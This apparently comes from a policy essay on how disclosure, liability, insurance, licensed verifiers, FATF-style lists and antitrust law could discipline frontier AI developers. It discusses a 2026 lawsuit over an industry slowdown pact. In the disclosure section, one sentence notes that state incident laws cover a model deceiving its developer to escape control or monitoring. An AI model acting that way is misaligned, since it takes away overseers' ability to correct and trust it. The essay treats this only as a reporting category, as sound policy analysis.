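The proposals differ in how much they leave to developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the House bill's earlier draft with plans from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the draft and Anthropic's plan, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would set the safety outcomes. Under OpenAI's plan, it would set only the auditing method, and developers could hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, but the difference is important because, under OpenAI's plan, a developer could pass an audit that followed the approved method even if its model was dangerous.

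Weil's objection, that developers would pick and pay their own verifiers, applies to most of these schemes. One law could also weaken another. SB 813 would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits, so they would have had less to fear from an accident and less need for insurance. Connecticut's weaker protection leaves more of the pressure from liability and insurance in place. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

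### Telling the public as well as investors

Companies tell investors about risks that could cost the company money, so their filings contain little about harm spread across society. A wider disclosure duty would require them to report serious harm to others even when they expected no financial loss.

Laws on serious AI incidents could strengthen private pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws in California and New York with the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so it could cover near misses, which an insurer would want to know about. But unlike the state laws, it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which an insurer would also want to know about.

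Customers can't act on a report that only a government office can read, though it may help regulators. Trout credits cybersecurity disclosure rules with making it harder for companies and insurers to hide incidents, and so leading them to put more effort into preventing harm.

The Financial Stability Forum wanted governments to encourage countries issuing bonds to state in the prospectus whether anyone had assessed their compliance with the standards, and what the assessment found. An AI developer could similarly state whether it had kept its Seoul commitments and whether an outsider had checked. This would cost little, and investors would no longer assume that a developer had complied just because it said nothing. The Forum also wanted financial centres to act together, so that issuers would not go to the one that required the least disclosure.

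### Public lists and access to markets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering, comes closest to providing an official list that private firms act on. Its standards are not legally binding, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks may respond by checking payments from these countries more closely or refusing them.

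The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when it was grey-listed. This is much stronger evidence of a market penalty than anything the Forum found among lenders in 2000, but it is not conclusive. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009) found no consistent effect of earlier blacklists on bank investment in tax havens. Listed countries also tend to have other problems that deter investors, which makes the effect of the list itself hard to isolate.

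Even the larger estimate doesn't show what a list could do without legal backing. Banks face heavy fines for handling dirty money, and EU law requires extra checks on dealings with countries on the EU's high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's. A cloud company or payment firm that dealt with a developer on a list of broken AI safety promises would face no such penalty. METR already publishes the names of Seoul signatories without a safety framework, and there is little sign that they have lost business as a result. For a list to have FATF's influence, governments would need to assess developers and place legal obligations on the companies that deal with them.

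A government could go further and let only compliant developers sell in its market. The Financial Stability Forum favoured giving more weight to standards when deciding whether to admit a foreign bank, but insisted on clear criteria so that governments would not use the standards to protect domestic firms. The danger of protectionism is at least as great in AI, where the United States and China both want their own developers to win. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows that a government can use its control over access to punish a developer for keeping a safety limit.

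### When companies agree to refuse a developer

Competing companies could penalize an AI developer without government involvement by agreeing not to do business with it. For example, a developer that loses one cloud provider can move to another, but not if all of them refuse it. Such an agreement may be illegal, however. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and these can include joint refusals to deal. A company acting alone remains largely free to refuse a customer.

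A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows how quickly this risk can arise. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for safety, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to improve products more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable.

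The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had replied that there was no need to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs use the first statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the second as evidence of intent. A company that asks whether cooperation is legal may therefore help someone sue it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their claims are unproven, and the case concerns developers limiting themselves, not suppliers refusing to serve one. But insurers or cloud companies considering a joint boycott would have good reason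 to study it.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that courts and agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

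An exemption also has little support in the Trump administration, which called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were more sympathetic and had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers may not need an exemption for much of their safety work, because existing law already gives them several ways to cooperate (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

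Companies that want to penalise careless developers can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately. An independent body could write the standard, auditors could certify developers, and each cloud company or insurer could choose for itself whether to require the certificate. Insurers have somewhat more freedom to cooperate, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts them from much of federal antitrust law. But the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, and Trout concludes that a mutual insurer could not arbitrarily shut out a developer. Without clear safety rules that applied to every member, the mutual would therefore have limited power over a careless developer.

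### When market discipline becomes regulation

Companies would face much less antitrust risk if a law required them to refuse to deal with a developer, because they would not need to agree with each other to do so. But they would then be carrying out the government's decision. The other measures leave private parties more choice.

| Measure | What the state decides | What private parties still decide |
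|---|---|---|
| Wider disclosure | What developers must reveal | Whether to respond |
| Liability | Who pays for harm | How much safety is worth buying or demanding |
| Compulsory insurance | Who needs cover, for what and how much | The premium and most safety conditions |
| Licensed verifiers | The safety outcomes and who may check them | How to test, and often which verifier to hire |
| Access to a market | The standard and the penalty | Whether to sell there |

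One test of whether a law still relies on market discipline is whether a customer, insurer or host that considers a standard pointless can still deal with a developer that ignores it. Disclosure and liability laws leave them that choice. If a developer needs a certificate to sell at all, its customers lose that choice and the standard is no longer voluntary.

Compulsory insurance is harder to classify. If there were ten insurers, a developer could reject one insurer's conditions and go to another. With Trout's single insurer, it would have no alternative, so a refusal would work much like losing a licence. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's decision in court because a public official had made it, but a developer turned away by a private insurer might have no similar right unless the law gave it one.
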